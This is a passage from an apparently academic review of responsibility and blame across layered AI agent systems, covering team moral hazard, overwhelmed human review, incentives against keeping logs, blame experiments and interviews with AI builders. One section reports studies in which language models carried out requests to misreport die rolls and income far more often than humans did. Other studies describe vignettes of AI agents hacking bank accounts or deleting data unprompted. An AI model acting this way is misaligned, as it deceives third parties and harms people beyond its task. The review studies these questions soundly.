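Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects. If she had never heard of the side effects, her degree of blame is 0 by her own beliefs, but a lawyer could argue that the medical literature described them and that she should have checked. The formula doesn't specify which beliefs to use, so whether opacity excuses the agent team depends on a judgement that someone has to make before doing the calculation.

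### Care when nobody can see who contributed

The parties also decide how much care to take, and this may depend on whether anyone can see their individual contributions. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström studied groups that share their joint output when nobody can observe how much effort each member makes. He proved that no rule for dividing the whole output among the members will lead every one of them to make the effort that is best for the group.

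Suppose the supplier, the maintainer, the agent team and the hospital each choose how much effort, *a*, to put into making the program reliable. The value they produce equals their total effort, and they share it equally. Each party's effort costs it *a*²/2, so its marginal cost is *a*. An extra unit of effort produces one unit of value, but the party that makes it receives only a quarter, so each party stops at *a* = 0.25. The group would do best if each party chose *a* = 1, where the marginal cost equals the full value of the extra effort.

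With efforts of 0.25, the four parties produce 1 and spend 0.125, leaving a surplus of 0.875. With efforts of 1, they would produce 4 and spend 2, leaving a surplus of 2. Opacity therefore removes more than half of the possible surplus, even though each party knows its own effort exactly.

A cleverer division would not solve the problem. Border (2004), in notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, fills gaps in the original proof and explains why. Suppose all four parties are making the best level of effort, and one cuts back slightly, so that output falls by a small amount. The effort it saves is worth about as much as the lost output, so to deter it, its pay must fall by at least that much. Since nobody knows who cut back, all four must lose that much pay. Total pay would then have to fall by about four times the drop in output, but under a rule that always hands out the whole output, total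 pay falls only as much as output does.

If everyone could observe every contribution, each party could receive the value of its own effort. Each would then choose an effort of 1, and the surplus would be 2. But a decision log may record only the agent team's contribution. In that case, the team could receive the value of its own effort while the other three shared the rest.

| What the parties can observe | Effort of each party | Total surplus |
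|---|---|---|
| Only the total | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| The total and the agent team's contribution | Agent team 1, others 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Every contribution | 1 | 2 |

Even the partial log helps everyone in this example, including the agent team, whose gain rises from about 0.22 to 0.5. The full log lets each of the four bear the consequences of its own work and doesn't concentrate them on the agent team.

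The loss from opacity grows with the number of parties. With equal shares and costs, two parties achieve 75% of the best possible surplus, four achieve 44% and ten achieve 19%. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, likewise find that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the employer sees only their joint output. These results support the essay's worry about layers better than the degree of responsibility does, though they concern how much care people take, not whom others may rightly blame.

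The result depends on the parties dividing everything they produce among themselves. Border describes a scheme that drops this condition and needs no record of anyone's effort. In the example, each party could receive 0.75 if total output reached 4, and nothing if it fell short. A party that expects the others to make an effort of 1 will do the same, because that effort costs 0.5 and cutting back would lose the 0.75. A hospital group could approximate this by withholding payment from every supplier whenever a candidate received a false invitation, regardless of which supplier was at fault.

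Such a scheme is fragile. If each party expects the others to do nothing, it will also do nothing, since it could reach 4 alone only at a cost of 8. The scheme also assumes that the parties don't mind risk. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that the scheme doesn't generally produce the best efforts when they do. With a language model involved, an invented time might get through even if everyone had been careful, so careful firms would sometimes go unpaid.

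Luck also affects how useful a log is. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), restates a principle that he and Steven Shavell published in 1979. An additional signal is valuable only if it provides information about what someone did that the existing signals don't. In his example of burglary insurance, if precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much he takes, the insurer should make the customer pay a fixed amount toward any claim and ignore the size of the loss, because it provides no information about the precautions.

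A long log can therefore be nearly useless for this purpose. The exact second at which the messaging service delivered the invitation is no evidence of how carefully the agent team tested its program. The line showing that the framework turned an error into an empty result is better evidence, because a test of calendar failures would have revealed this behavior. Records from other firms can also help. If every program running on the same model began inventing interview times that Thursday, a change at the supplier would be a more likely explanation than carelessness in one team.

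### More decisions than anyone can read

Records are useful only if somebody has time to read them. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Oleg Romanchuk and Roman Bondar define a responsibility vacuum as a case where a decision has taken effect but nobody had both authority over it and the capacity to understand it. Authority is the formal right to make the decision. Capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, the decision's inputs, how it came about and how it might go wrong.

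Romanchuk and Bondar apply the analysis beyond code, to any work in which software produces decisions quickly and a person must approve each one. They write G for the rate at which decisions arrive and H for the rate at which a person can properly verify them. While G is no higher than H, the reviewer can understand each decision. As G rises, the reviewer has less time for each one and eventually approves decisions because an automated test passed. They call this *ritual review*, in which the reviewer still signs off on decisions but no longer understands them.

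At six minutes per log, reading the logs of the essay developer's 10,000 weekly interviews takes 1,000 hours. One reviewer working 40 hours a week can read 400 of them, or 4%. If that reviewer had to sign off on all 10,000, they could spend about 14 seconds on each.

This vacuum would exist even if every log were perfectly clear, because the reviewer would still run out of time. The log might even hide the problem. Romanchuk and Bondar point out that an approval looks the same in the records whether the reviewer studied the decision or glanced at a tick. An entry reading "approved by recruiter" would prove that the recruiter had the authority to approve the decision, but not that she had the capacity to assess it.

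The argument depends on conditions that an organisation can change. Romanchuk and Bondar assume that a person must formally approve every decision, that authority attaches to individual decisions and that nobody owns them as a batch. They also assume that the organisation favours speed over checking and that G can exceed any fixed H. They suggest giving the batch or the whole system an owner, slowing the software until people can verify its decisions, or letting it decide and holding the organisation liable for the results.

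The essay's developer takes responsibility for the whole batch by calling every failure "mine". Such an owner can't understand every decision but can understand the batch by sampling it. If 1% of the interviews contain an invented time, a reviewer who reads 400 randomly chosen logs has a 98% chance of finding at least one. If only one in 10,000 does, the chance is 4%, and the owner will probably hear about it from a candidate instead.

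*The Responsibility Vacuum* contains no data. Romanchuk and Bondar say that the vacuum follows from their assumptions and needs no empirical validation, and they describe their examples as schematic. This is a fair defence of a definition but a poor one of their further claim that adding automated checks makes the vacuum worse, because that claim predicts how reviewers behave. They reason that each new check gives a busy reviewer another green tick, which is quicker to read than the underlying evidence, so the reviewer looks at less of that evidence and gradually loses the habit.

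The claim holds only for some checks. Suppose the hospital's recruiter must approve all 10,000 invitations, and the agent team adds a tick for correct spelling and another for a polite tone. The recruiter has no more time than before and has new reasons to skip checking the calendar. Suppose instead that the team adds a check that compares every proposed time with the calendar, sends the matching invitations automatically and passes the other 300 to the recruiter. She needs 30 hours to read them, so G has fallen below H. She understands the invitations she approves, but a person no longer approves every decision, and someone would have to take responsibility for the 9,700 invitations that nobody read.

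A check can also raise H. If it displayed the proposed time beside the calendar entry and cut the reading time from six minutes to one, the reviewer could handle 2,400 logs a week. Romanchuk and Bondar reply that such improvements only move the threshold, because some G exceeds any given H. This holds for software that can produce unlimited code, but a hospital can't interview more nurses than apply, so whether its reviewers are overwhelmed depends on the actual values of G and H.

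"Worse" is also ambiguous here, since it can mean that more decisions are wrong or that nobody understands the individual decision any longer. Romanchuk and Bondar object to the loss of understanding, but accept that automated checks make software more correct. A good calendar check would save many candidates a wasted journey even if the recruiter stopped reading the logs. The candidate would probably accept that nobody understood the decision if the check prevented a trip to an interview that didn't exist.

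### The incentive not to keep a log

If a log makes it easier to blame the agent team, the team has a reason not to keep one. In an invented example, the program is expected to cause harm of 100. Without a log, nobody can tell the parties' contributions apart, and the agent team pays for 25% of the harm. A log would save the team 30 by making repairs quicker, but it would raise the team's share to 70%.

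| Choice | Team's share of the harm | Saved on repairs | Cost to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep no log | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Keep a log | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Keep no log, if a missing log raises the share to 80% | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Keeping a log would save the four parties 30 in total, but the team does better without one. The other three would save 45, so they could pay the team 20 to keep a log and everyone would gain. If they don't, a penalty for missing records could also lead the team to keep one, and some courts do presume that evidence a party withholds would have hurt its case. In this example, the team would keep a log whenever its share without one exceeded 40%.

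The result depends mostly on the 70% figure, which assumes that the log usually counts against the team. If the team expected the log to leave it with 70% of the harm half the time and 10% the other half, its average share would be 40%, and keeping the log would cost only 10. The example also assumes that no one else has a record. But OpenAI, the model supplier, receives the text of every conversation, and any records it has kept may count against a team that keeps none.

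Economists have modelled closely related choices. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) study firms that must investigate their own pollution before they can reduce it. They describe how the brewer Coors discovered during a costly internal review that spilled beer was releasing illegal emissions. Colorado's regulator, which would never otherwise have known about the emissions, then used the company's disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines.

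In this model, a regulator is more likely to discover a harm if the firm has already investigated it. Suppose the harm is 100, the fine is 200, and the chance of discovery is 50% after an investigation but 20% without one. A firm that has investigated faces an expected fine of 100, equal to the harm, so it will fix any problem that costs less than 100 to repair. If the repair costs 60, society is better off if the firm investigates and fixes the problem. But the firm's expected fine is only 40 if it doesn't investigate, which is less than the cost of the repair, so it chooses not to.

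Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic remedy is to raise the fine for firms that did not investigate. In this example, that fine would have to be 500 to restore the expected fine to 100. They recognise that regulators often can't observe how hard a firm looked, and suggest relying on signs such as whether it disclosed the violation itself. It is easier to see whether an agent team has a log, but harder to tell whether the log is complete.

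Guerra and Parisi (2022), in *Investing in Private Evidence*, model people deciding whether to buy recording devices such as dashcams and black boxes before any accident. They assume the owner is equally likely to turn out careful or careless. If only the owner may use the recording in court, it helps a careful owner and never hurts a careless one. If the opponent can demand the recording, it hurts a careless owner, so people invest less in recording. Guerra and Parisi conclude that courts would receive more evidence if opponents could not demand recordings.

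That conclusion would do little to help the hospital if the agent team alone could decide when to produce its log, because the hospital would then see the log mainly when it cleared the team. Guerra and Parisi also suggest that a party which must overcome a presumption of fault has good reason to keep records, but they leave the formal analysis for later. Parisi, Pi and Guerra, in *Access to Evidence in Private International Law*, analyse how the burden of proof and the rules on access to evidence together affect the incentive to keep records.

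There is some evidence that the incentive affects real organisations. According to Guerra and Parisi, a 2012 study by Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker suggests that hospitals reduced their use of electronic medical records in American states that made electronic evidence easier for opponents in a lawsuit to obtain. Medical records are not decision logs, but hospitals need them for treatment at least as much as developers need traces for repairs.

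Firms also have a reason to keep records, because records are useful. Jennings (2024) argues that even criminals keep them, often for sensible reasons such as managing and expanding their activity. In the invented example, a log that saved the team more than 45 in repairs would be worth keeping despite the blame. The same may well be true for a firm as busy as the essay developer's, which would struggle to find its faults without traces. It could still delete each trace once the engineers had finished with it, and have no record left by the time a candidate complained.

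## Experiments on blame and delegation

Formal models can measure how much an omission mattered, but they don't predict whom people will blame for it. Economists and psychologists study this by staging or describing a decision that passes through several parties, then recording whom people punish or blame. Some of these experiments involve only people, so they show how delegation affects blame without software.

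### Handing an unfair choice to someone else

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) had groups of four students in Zurich divide 20 points, which they later exchanged for money. One member, the dictator, could choose a fair split of 5 points each or an unfair split that gave 9 each to the dictator and a second player and 1 each to the two receivers. In some sessions, the dictator could instead hand the choice to the second player, the delegee. One randomly selected receiver could then give up a point to deduct up to seven from the other players.

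When a delegee chose the unfair split, receivers punished mainly the delegee and hardly punished the dictator. Dictators seem to have expected this, because they delegated three times as often when receivers could punish as when they couldn't.

Dictators avoided substantial punishment by delegating. About 40% of delegees chose the unfair split, so a dictator who delegated could expect 6.6 points before any punishment, compared with 9 for choosing the unfair split directly. Delegating was still the most profitable choice, so receivers must have taken more than 2.4 points on average from dictators who chose the unfair split themselves.

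In another version, the dictator could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. This also shifted some of the blame, but less than delegating to a person did. An agent team that leaves a choice to a language model may likewise avoid only some of the blame, if people think of the model as more like a die than a colleague.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose that punishment depends on how much each player's action changed the probability of the unfair split. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on a dislike of unequal outcomes or a wish to repay unkindness. A dictator who delegates leaves open the chance that the delegee will be fair. Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary*, removed that chance by letting the intermediary choose only between two unfair splits. But dictators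 who delegated still received less punishment than those who chose selfishly themselves, and the powerless intermediary received more when the dictator delegated than when the dictator chose.

Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, found a similar effect with an intermediary who did nothing. A dictator could keep $10 instead of sharing it with a poorer player, or could take the money from an intermediary, who then had nothing left to share. A fourth player saw every move and could punish only the dictator. This player punished less when the money came from the intermediary, although the poorer player was no better off.

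In these experiments, people blamed the first party less even though they knew exactly what it had done. Coffman's punishers saw every move, and Bartling and Fischbacher's receivers set a punishment for each possible sequence of choices. The essay's developer thinks responsibility spreads because nobody can see where a decision happened, but such opacity can't explain these results.

A log would give the hospital and the candidate the kind of information that these punishers already had. If the hospital is like the dictator and the agent team is like the delegee, that information would concentrate blame on the team, as the developer expects. But the team also delegates, because it lets the model choose the words. A log showing that the model chose them might reduce the team's blame.

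Delegating only the announcement of a decision can increase punishment. Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame* reports an experiment in which either the decision-maker or a spokesperson told recipients about a decision. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair decision. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to the spokespersons' style of delivery. If a hospital has its program tell candidates about cancelled interviews, the candidates may similarly become angrier with everyone involved.

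Delegation can also change how people behave before anyone blames them. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered participants money to agree to the killing of a mouse. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if at least one member agreed. A larger share agreed in the groups, mainly because they doubted that their choice would decide the outcome. Like one step in a chain of safeguards, a refusal saved the mice only if the other seven members also refused. The agent team might likewise put less effort into a calendar warning if it expects the hospital's recruiters to ignore it.

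### Telling a machine to cheat

People can give a machine instructions so general that they never have to mention the part they would be ashamed of. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people take advantage of this. Participants watched ten rolls of a die in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw.

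In the first study, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or had a machine do it. One group wrote rules for what the machine should report for each number. A second group trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of examples, in which the reports were always accurate, sometimes too high or always a six. A third group gave the machine a general goal by setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

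| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| Through a machine, with explicit rules | about 75% |
| Through a machine, with training examples | about 50% |
| Through a machine, with a general goal | about 15% |

A second study with 801 people gave almost the same results, even though participants could now choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, whichever kind of instruction they had to use. The percentages are not perfectly comparable, because the dial had seven positions but there were only three sets of examples. The main findings still held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers directly.

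These results support part of the essay's claim about opacity. A hospital manager who would never write "offer interviews that don't exist" might willingly tell the agent team to book as many interviews as possible. The vaguer instruction leaves the dishonest part to the program, so the manager can later say that nobody asked for it. That excuse is much harder to make if a rule allows the program to offer only times listed in the calendar.

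Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group to predict what a machine trained on each set of examples would do, and the most common prediction was correct each time. Participants could therefore choose the dishonest examples knowing that the machine would cheat, which makes them responsible for the cheating even though they never described it.

Köbis and colleagues measured how much cheating people requested, not how responsible they felt or how much others blamed them. The researchers think a vague instruction makes cheating morally easier because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. This is plausible, but participants' answers to questions about their moral emotions showed no clear pattern.

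In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a language model. By their own account, they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and for no more from the model than from the human. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants asked for slightly more cheating from the model. On average, they wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for a human.

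People and language models differed more in how they carried out the instructions. Across the two tasks, people followed only roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while four language models followed roughly 60% to 95%. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating more than a general reminder about honesty did.

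Delegating to software can therefore remove a safeguard. A human recruiter whose manager pressed for more bookings might refuse to invent an interview, and that check is lost when the task goes to a program that complies.

### Blaming an AI and its user

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five studies of how people in Britain and the United States judge harm involving an AI. Participants read about an AI that hacked into bank accounts and caused millions of dollars in losses. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the losses and how much it was to blame. They also rated whether the party could have foreseen the outcome and how likely the losses would have been without it.

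The first study had 50 participants. In their version, a man named Henry Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided by itself to hack the bank. On average, participants rated the AI at 80 and Brown at 42 for causing the losses, and the AI at 78 and Brown at 45 for blame. When participants explained their ratings, 26% mentioned intentions or foresight, and 20% mentioned autonomy.

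The second study divided about 160 people among three versions. When Brown explicitly ordered the hacking, his average blame was 87 and the AI's was 47. When he asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, his blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. The averages were almost the same, 49 and 73, when the AI also set itself the goal of getting money. People seem to have cared mostly about who chose the harmful method.

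For the third study, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles and recruited another 160 people. When the AI told Brown to hack the bank and he obeyed, participants gave him an average blame rating of 87 and the AI 57. When the AI told him only to make money and he chose to hack the bank, they rated him 94 and the AI 26. An AI that made the same choice had earlier received 74, so participants blamed a human more than a machine for that choice.

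Earlier evidence on this comparison is mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, but also one by Stuart and Kneer in which participants blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same farming decision.

The false interview invitation most resembles the version in which the AI chose the method, since nobody at the hospital told the program to invent a time. The candidate might therefore blame the program more than the recruiter who used it. But participants in the first three studies could rate only an AI and one person. Those who held the company behind the AI responsible could not record that, except perhaps in the AI's score.

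### Adding the company behind the AI

In the fourth study, Carro and Lagnado gave 160 new participants a story that included the AI's developer. In one version, Brown ordered the hacking, and the developer had found in tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, Brown asked only for money and left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, and the developer had skipped adequate safety tests that could have predicted the failure.

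The average blame ratings from this study and the fifth appear below, with those from the second study for comparison.

| Who chose the hacking, and which parties participants rated | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chose; user and AI | 87 | 47 | – |
| User chose; developer added | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User chose; AI split into two parts | 93 | language model 48, agentic part 50 | – |
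| AI chose; user and AI | 50 | 74 | – |
| AI chose; developer added | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| AI chose; AI split into two parts | 28 | language model 70, agentic part 79 | – |

When the AI chose the hacking, participants blamed the developer most, even though it was further from the harm than the AI. They also rated the developer highest for causing the losses, at 82, compared with 73 for the AI and 38 for Brown, though the difference between the developer and the AI was not statistically significant. When Brown ordered the hacking, participants blamed him most but still gave the developer 78.

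The developer's presence also seems to have lowered the ratings of the user, Brown. When the AI chose to hack, his causal rating fell from 50.9 in the second study to 38.1 in the fourth, and his blame rating fell from 49.7 to 36.4, even though the new story made him look more careless. When he had ordered the hacking himself, neither rating fell significantly.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human actor affects how people judge other humans but not how they judge the AI. The evidence for this contrast is weak. The AI's average blame also fell, from 74 to 68, and the developer's presence had no statistically significant effect on the gap between the user and the AI. The comparison also involves different groups of people from separate studies, and the falls in Brown's ratings were only just significant.

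Even so, the result goes against the idea that extra contributors leave no one responsible for a decision. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could have given everyone a low score, but they gave the developer a high one, apparently because it had neglected a precaution. If the candidate learned that the agent team had never tested what happens when the calendar fails, she would probably blame the team too.

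She would first need to learn about the missing test. Carro and Lagnado's participants read that investigators had discovered the developer's failure, but the six lines of the agent's log contain nothing comparable. Someone who read only those lines would know about as much as the participants in the second study, who blamed the AI more than its user. Readers would be more likely to blame the team if they also had records of how it developed and tested the program.

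It is harder to say how people would divide blame between the agent team and the model supplier, because a single developer made the whole AI in the story.

### Splitting the AI into parts

The fifth study came closer to this by splitting the AI into two parts. Its 160 participants read that a language model had interpreted Brown's request and planned the steps, and that an "agentic tool" had then taken the login details and transferred the money. When the AI chose the hacking, participants rated the agentic tool higher than the language model on both causation (78 against 69) and blame (79 against 70). When Brown had ordered the hacking, the differences between the two were small and not significant.

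Carro and Lagnado compare the language model to someone who instigates a crime and the agentic part to someone who carries it out. In an earlier experiment with two humans, people saw the one who carried out the act as more of a cause, probably because that person was closer to the harm. By this reasoning, the candidate would blame the part of the program that sent the message more than the model that made up the time. But the program's messaging service is ordinary code that delivers whatever it receives, while the tool in Carro and Lagnado's story acted "autonomously", which may have made it easier to blame.

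An agent team usually builds the agentic part, so its higher rating gives some support to the idea that responsibility concentrates there. But the participants rated the software, not the people who made it. The ratings of the two parts also differed by about ten points, much less than either differed from the user's rating.

In this study, Brown's causal rating was 25, about half of what it had been when participants rated the AI as a whole, and his blame rating fell from 50 to 28. This is the best experimental support for the claim that layers spread responsibility, because a short description of two components was enough to make the person who used them look less responsible. But the participants knew what each component had done, so the fall came from having more parties to consider, not from opacity.

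Carro and Lagnado also report that splitting the AI into two parts reduced its causal rating from 79.5 to 68.7. They say they averaged the two parts' ratings, but 68.7 is the language model's rating alone, and the average would be 73.5. The study therefore does not clearly show that an AI looks less responsible when people think of it as several components.

### When jurors cannot blame the AI

A court can't order a language model to pay compensation, so people who blame the model must eventually decide who else is responsible for its share. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. Each juror read two of four stories about accidental harm, such as an AI deleting a business's data or revealing an author's unpublished manuscript. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that offered it and the AI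 itself.

Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. They did so more often when the company had also contributed to the harm. In the data story, 37% of the answers assigned fault to the AI, compared with 10% in a story about a weight-loss plan, where the company had not contributed to the harm. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and did not want to blame the company separately.

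Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. They call it *blame leakage* when the AI's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. How often this happened depends on how one expects the jurors to reassign that share. In one example, a juror originally gave the AI 15% of the fault for the leaked manuscript.

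| Division of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror's first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

This juror shifted blame to the victim and the user by either standard, and even gave the company less than before. If the company should take the AI's whole share, too much blame went to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 answers (73%). It went only to the victim in 23 of these, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17. If the three shares should grow in proportion, too much blame went to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

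The higher figure depends on the view that an AI's creator should answer for it. Some jurors held that view, and one wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." The lower figure is better evidence that people actively shift blame towards victims and users. Even that figure may be too high, because some jurors may have changed their minds between the two divisions of fault, and no comparison group divided the fault twice without being told to leave out the AI.

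In the hospital case, a juror who first blamed the program might later shift some of that blame to the candidate for not confirming the appointment. A log could make this shift harder to justify by showing that she received a definite invitation. It could also help the company by showing that a recruiter had approved the message.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested why jurors give one party more fault than another. They ranked parties that had unintentionally caused harm on two features, whether the party had an obligation to prevent the harm and whether it had the capacity to do so. Once jurors could no longer assign fault to the AI, the party with more of these features received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. Randomly reassigning each juror's shares among the parties would have produced the same result in about 58%.

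This supports blaming the agent team, which could easily have checked each time against the calendar and arguably should have. It also suggests that a contract giving the hospital's recruiters the job of approving invitations would increase the hospital's share of the blame. But when two parties had the same features, jurors gave them shares within ten percentage points of each other in only 37% of comparisons. People agreed more on who deserved the most blame than on how much each party deserved.

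In the last part of the experiment, jurors learned how their percentages would affect compensation. Some of the rules had thresholds where a small change in a percentage could make a large difference. For example, a victim with half the fault could receive nothing. Jurors moved a party across a threshold in only 10 of 258 answers under such rules, compared with 3 of 131 in a comparison group. One juror reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before, which suggests that people don't always write down their actual reasons for choosing a number.

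### Testing the effect of a log

None of these researchers tested whether participants given a decision log blamed the agent's builders more or less than participants who weren't given one. No other published experiment appears to have tested this either, so the essay's claim about legibility has no direct experimental test.

Explanations have received more attention than logs. Lima and colleagues first argued, without testing it, that explanations might move blame away from designers. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha found that whether an AI was explainable did not affect how much people blamed it, its developers or its users. This counts against both the hope that explanations direct blame at developers and the fear that they deflect it. But a log records each step that led to a decision, which is different from explaining the decision.

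The experiments by Carro and Lagnado and by Nguyen and colleagues show how people assign blame when they already know what each party did. The results are useful for predicting how a hospital might react to a complete and well-explained log, but they can't show whom people blame when the facts are missing, or how far a log would change their minds.

The hospital case could be the basis for an experiment with three groups. The first would read only the candidate's complaint, and the second would also read the six lines of the log. The third would read the log and a record of the meeting where the agent team decided to leave out the calendar check. Each participant would then rate how much blame the model, its supplier, the framework maintainer, the team and the hospital each deserve.

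If the second group blamed the team more than the first group, the essay's developer would be right about logs. If only the third group blamed the team more than the first, the records of the team's own choices would matter more than the trace of what its agent did. The second group might also blame the team less than the first, if the log drew attention to the model or the framework.

Participants should include people who manage recruitment, because they know what they can reasonably expect from a supplier. They should also be able to impose a penalty, such as withholding part of a payment. Carro and Lagnado's participants could blame anyone without giving anything up, whereas Bartling and Fischbacher's receivers had to give up a point to punish someone.

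A second experiment could test whether logs change people's behavior. Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which could discourage people from asking for dishonest work. Researchers could repeat the die-roll task and tell half the participants that someone will read their instructions and question them about the result. If those participants set the dial closer to accuracy than the others, knowing about the review would have affected their choices before any wrongdoing occurred.

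## Interviews with people who build AI systems

The essay's claim about opacity is partly that builders disown whatever happens in other people's code. Experiments on how outsiders assign blame can't test that. Researchers have instead asked builders which problems they consider their responsibility and, more recently, whether they feel they own code that an AI wrote.

### Passing the question along the chain

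For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. The participants, all but one of them men, included employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, as well as four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. Widder and Nafus found them through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid recruitment services and referrals from other participants. Most interviews lasted about an hour. Participants were asked which ethical issues they saw as within their ability and responsibility to address, according to Widder's later summary, *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* (2023).

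Participants readily agreed that AI could cause harm, but almost always thought that somebody outside their own team should deal with it. People who built general-purpose tools thought this was up to whoever used the tools. One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment and has a customer who turns the pipe into gun barrels. He didn't see how he could prevent that when he hadn't made the gun.

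An engineer in the middle of the chain had combined existing components into a demonstration of machine translation. He did not take full responsibility for the open-source framework because it was someone else's project. He also expected the next engineer to know about bias in translations, and said that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Widder and Nafus thought he was describing his job as he saw it, not making excuses.

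People closer to the final product had more control but did not always want it. The technical lead at a firm that made virtual-reality software for defence clients said his company vetted its customers. He was also glad that programme managers dealt with customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". The firm was changing its process to keep him out of customer conversations altogether.

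Other participants saw ethical questions as outside their job. One had no time set aside for them. A researcher who regularly talked to customers said that filling in ethics assessments was not his role, so software engineers often did it, although he suspected he was better placed to do it. Some teams gave this paperwork to contractors.

In the hospital case, the framework maintainer could likewise say the agent team was responsible, the agent team could say the hospital was, and the hospital could blame the program it had bought. Each answer sounds reasonable on its own, but together they leave the candidate with nobody to complain to.

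These interviews support the claim that layered software leads builders to disown problems, but missing knowledge is only part of the explanation. Widder argues that modular work scatters the knowledge people need in order to feel responsible. For example, a student building software to detect cancer didn't know how the X-ray machine had produced his images. But Widder and Nafus doubt that better documentation would have helped, because he was too far from the clinic to interpret it. The technical lead was avoiding knowledge he could have had, the researcher who talked to customers already had it, and a log would not have changed either man's job description.

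In one case, seeing the people who would be monitored did make an engineer feel responsible. A potential client asked her computer-vision team to track the movements of garment workers. She watched the client's videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the software would report them for taking a break. Her team kept the project at low priority until the client gave up. Widder and Nafus suggest that she may have been the only person to look at the footage.

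The interview studies report themes and quotations but do not count how many participants gave each kind of answer. They therefore show how builders disown problems, but not how common this is.

### Located accountability

Widder and Nafus interpret their interviews using *located accountability*, an idea from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. On this view, everyone who works on a system sees it from a particular position and knows only part of it. They should therefore answer for what they can see and do from that position, and they should answer to the people their work connects them with. Suchman described developing a system as "entry into the networks of working relations" rather than as making a separate device.

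On this view, the maintainer can't be expected to know about the hospital's calendar, but owes developers who use the framework a clear account of what happens when a search fails. The agent team owes the hospital an account of what candidates receive when that happens. This standard is less demanding than checklists that require every engineer to foresee every harm, but it doesn't allow any party to ignore the rest of the chain.

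Widder and Nafus offer three ways forward. The first is to accept modular work and divide the ethical tasks more clearly. For example, a document listing a model's known flaws could accompany the software, and each firm could add what it had learned. The document would resemble a log that several firms keep together. But, as Widder and Nafus recognise, people outside the chain, such as the candidate, would have no way to contribute.

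The second approach strengthens the connections between firms, through contracts and customers who question their suppliers. Firms can also make misuse harder, even though they can't prevent it. One participant's team had removed tools that made it easy to turn face-detection software into software for identifying people.

The third approach rejects modular work and builds software together with the people it will affect. Widder and Nafus give the example of the researcher Mary Gray, who met weekly with community health workers in North Carolina for 19 months, then less often for another six, to produce a patient intake form.

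The second approach looks the most practical for the hospital. Before signing a contract, the hospital could ask the agent team what the program tells candidates when the calendar is down, and the team could answer without seeing inside the model. Widder and Nafus did not test any of these proposals. *Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025), a literature review, still lists located accountability as a future direction and counts modularity and the supply chain metaphor among four common barriers to responsible AI.

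### Clients, experts and users

In an earlier set of interviews, builders attributed responsibility to the people with power over them more than to other people's code. For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from private companies, the public sector and universities. The practitioners' projects included government chatbots, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Orr and Davis left "ethics" undefined so that participants would apply their own ideas of it.

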